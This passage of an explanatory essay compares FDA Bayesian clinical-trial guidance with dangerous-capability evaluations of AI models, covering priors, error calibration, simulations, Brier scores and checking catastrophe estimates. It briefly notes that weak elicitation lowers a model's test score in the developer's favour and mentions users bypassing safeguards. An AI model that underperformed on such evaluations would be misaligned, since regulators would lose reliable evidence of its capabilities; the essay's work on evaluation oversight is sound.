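| Type I error rate of at most 2.5% | 97% for the uniform prior, 90% for Beta(4, 6) | Passes | Passes |
| Direct reading, with a 5% chance of error acceptable | 95% | Passes | Fails |
| Weighing losses, with L = 99 | 99% | Fails | Fails |

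When the regulator sets the cut-off c to match an error rate, the prior becomes irrelevant in a test this simple. Whatever prior the developer chooses, the regulator adjusts c until the model passes with 4 or fewer successes and fails with 5. This protects the regulator from a favourable prior, but the posterior probability in the report then has no influence on the decision.

It therefore matters when the FDA will require this. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, read the FDA's draft as insisting on Type I error control when the prior is uninformative and dropping it when the prior is informative. They consider dropping it a major break with the past. The draft itself says only that calibration "may be useful" with uninformative priors. The American Association for Cancer Research asked for clarification on when companies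 may interpret the posterior directly (AACR, 2026), and RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports a similar request from the industry group BIO.

Ji (2026) thinks the effects of tying a Bayesian rule to a frequentist error rate are unclear, and cites Frank Harrell's objection that mixing the two causes confusion (*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*). Wilson and Mortillo observe that the FDA's medical device centre has lately seemed more comfortable with Bayesian designs that also control Type I error (*FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*).

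### Priors and simulations under the guidance

The FDA wants companies to specify and justify the prior in the trial protocol, before they have any results. A company that uses outside evidence should describe all relevant sources, including unfavourable ones, and explain why it left any out. It should also state how much information the prior contains, for example as an equivalent number of patients. By that measure, a Beta(4, 6) prior is equivalent to 10 tasks. The final report should show how the results change under other reasonable priors.

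The guidance warns about prior evidence that is too strong. If a company counted adult trials in full when testing a drug in children, the adult results alone might meet the criterion, regardless of the results in children. The same thing can happen with AI models. In the earlier example, a predecessor failed 25 tasks. Adding those failures to a uniform prior puts the new model's threshold probability at 0.3% before it has attempted any tasks.

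The FDA describes a mixture prior as one remedy. Suppose the developer gives 50% weight to the prior that includes the 25 old failures and 50% to the uniform prior. If the new model solves 9 of 50 tasks, that result is about three times as probable under the uniform prior as under the other prior, so the weight on the old failures falls to 26% and the threshold probability is 32%. If the new model solves only 2, the weight rises to 89%. The developer still has to choose the initial weights, but doesn't have to decide in advance exactly how similar the two models are.

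Companies also need to show how their criterion would perform. Harrell's *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design* contrasts two questions that simulations can answer about this. A frequentist asks how often a trial gives a positive result when there is no effect, while a Bayesian asks how often a positive result is wrong. The FDA accepts the Bayesian question where it has agreed that Type I error calibration is unnecessary, and *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026) calls this a first for the agency.

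The answer depends on how the true effects are distributed, so the FDA separates the prior that the company uses in its analysis from the "design prior" that generates the true effects in the simulations. In the table, the developer always uses the uniform prior and clears a model if P is below 5%, but the true success rates follow three different distributions.

| True spread of success rates | Models cleared | Cleared models that are over 20% |
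|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 19) | 87% | 0.03% |
| Uniform | 12% | 1.1% |
| Beta(4, 6) | 2.4% | 8.4% |

If most models are as strong as assumed in the last row, more than 8% of the cleared models are over the threshold, which exceeds the developer's 5% limit. A regulator could ask for this table before the test and require a stricter cut-off if it found that row's assumption plausible.

### Where drug trials and AI evaluations differ

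A drug company usually has to show that an effect exists, so careless work tends to hurt its case. If patients skip doses or doctors record outcomes badly, the drug will look less effective. An AI developer has to show that a capability is absent, so careless elicitation helps its case by lowering the score. Rules that work for drug trials may therefore be too lenient for AI evaluations unless someone also checks the elicitation.

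A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas a developer may update an AI model within months, and users can add tools that the testers never tried. Data from one trial of a drug are good evidence about the next, which is why the FDA allowed the makers of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, to combine an earlier trial with the main one. Test results from an older AI model are weaker evidence about a newer one because the two are different products.

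The FDA discusses the success criterion with the company before the trial and can refuse approval afterwards. AI developers have mostly chosen their own thresholds, tests and cut-offs. Gelman and colleagues want success criteria agreed in advance and worry that companies will choose a favourable prior. Both concerns are greater when the company also decides whether it has met the criterion.

Even at the FDA, a criterion doesn't determine the decision; the draft describes it as a point of discussion about whether a trial could contribute to the evidence for approval. Gelman and colleagues cite a survey of 912 applications that found the agency didn't consistently refer to its earlier reasoning, and they suggest that Bayesian methods could make the agency's decisions more consistent. AI regulators could expect the same difficulty, whatever cut-off they adopted.

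### Checking stated probabilities

A 5% cut-off protects the public only if about one in twenty models given a 5% probability of being over the threshold are in fact over it. An evaluator whose stated probabilities match outcomes in this way is well calibrated. To check this, a regulator would collect many reports, group them by stated probability, use much larger tests to find which models were over the threshold, and compare the share in each group with the stated probability. If 100 reports each stated 1.6% and those figures were right, the chance of finding 6 or more models over the threshold would be less than 1%.

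Calibration isn't enough by itself. If 40 of 200 models are over the threshold, an evaluator who reports 20% for every model is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish the models that are over from the rest. Another evaluator might report 4% for 150 models, of which 6 are over, and 68% for the other 50, of which 34 are over. These probabilities are equally well calibrated but far more useful. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the model is over, 0 if not), so lower is better. The first evaluator scores 0.16 and the second scores 0.083.

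The statisticians Donald Rubin and Roderick Little have argued for combining Bayesian and frequentist methods along these lines, an approach often called calibrated Bayes. The analyst draws conclusions from a posterior but uses frequentist checks to decide whether the model and prior are good enough. An evaluator using this approach would report the 1.6% and how often the same method had been wrong in simulations, including ones with related tasks and success rates close to the threshold.

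Evaluators could also use real scores from many older models on several thousand tasks. They could repeatedly draw 50 tasks for each model, compute P, and compare it with the model's success rate on the full set. This would be an easy way to test the prior and the arithmetic, and it would quickly reveal a method that treated clustered tasks as independent, but it couldn't show whether the tasks measure anything dangerous.

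Catastrophes are so rare that a regulator has almost no data for checking a developer's estimate of their probability. Suppose a developer says that each release has a 0.1% chance of leading to a catastrophe, but the true figure might be 1%. The chance of 50 releases without a catastrophe is 95% if the developer is right and 61% if the true figure is 1%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 to 1. At 20 releases a year, it would take about 15 years without a catastrophe to rule out the 1% figure at the 5% level.

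A regulator can instead check the developer's forecasts of more frequent events, such as how a model will score on an outside evaluator's test or whether users will bypass a safeguard within a month. A poor record on these would be a strong reason to distrust the 0.1%, but a good record would be weaker evidence for it, since a developer can predict test scores well and still misjudge how often a high score leads to disaster.
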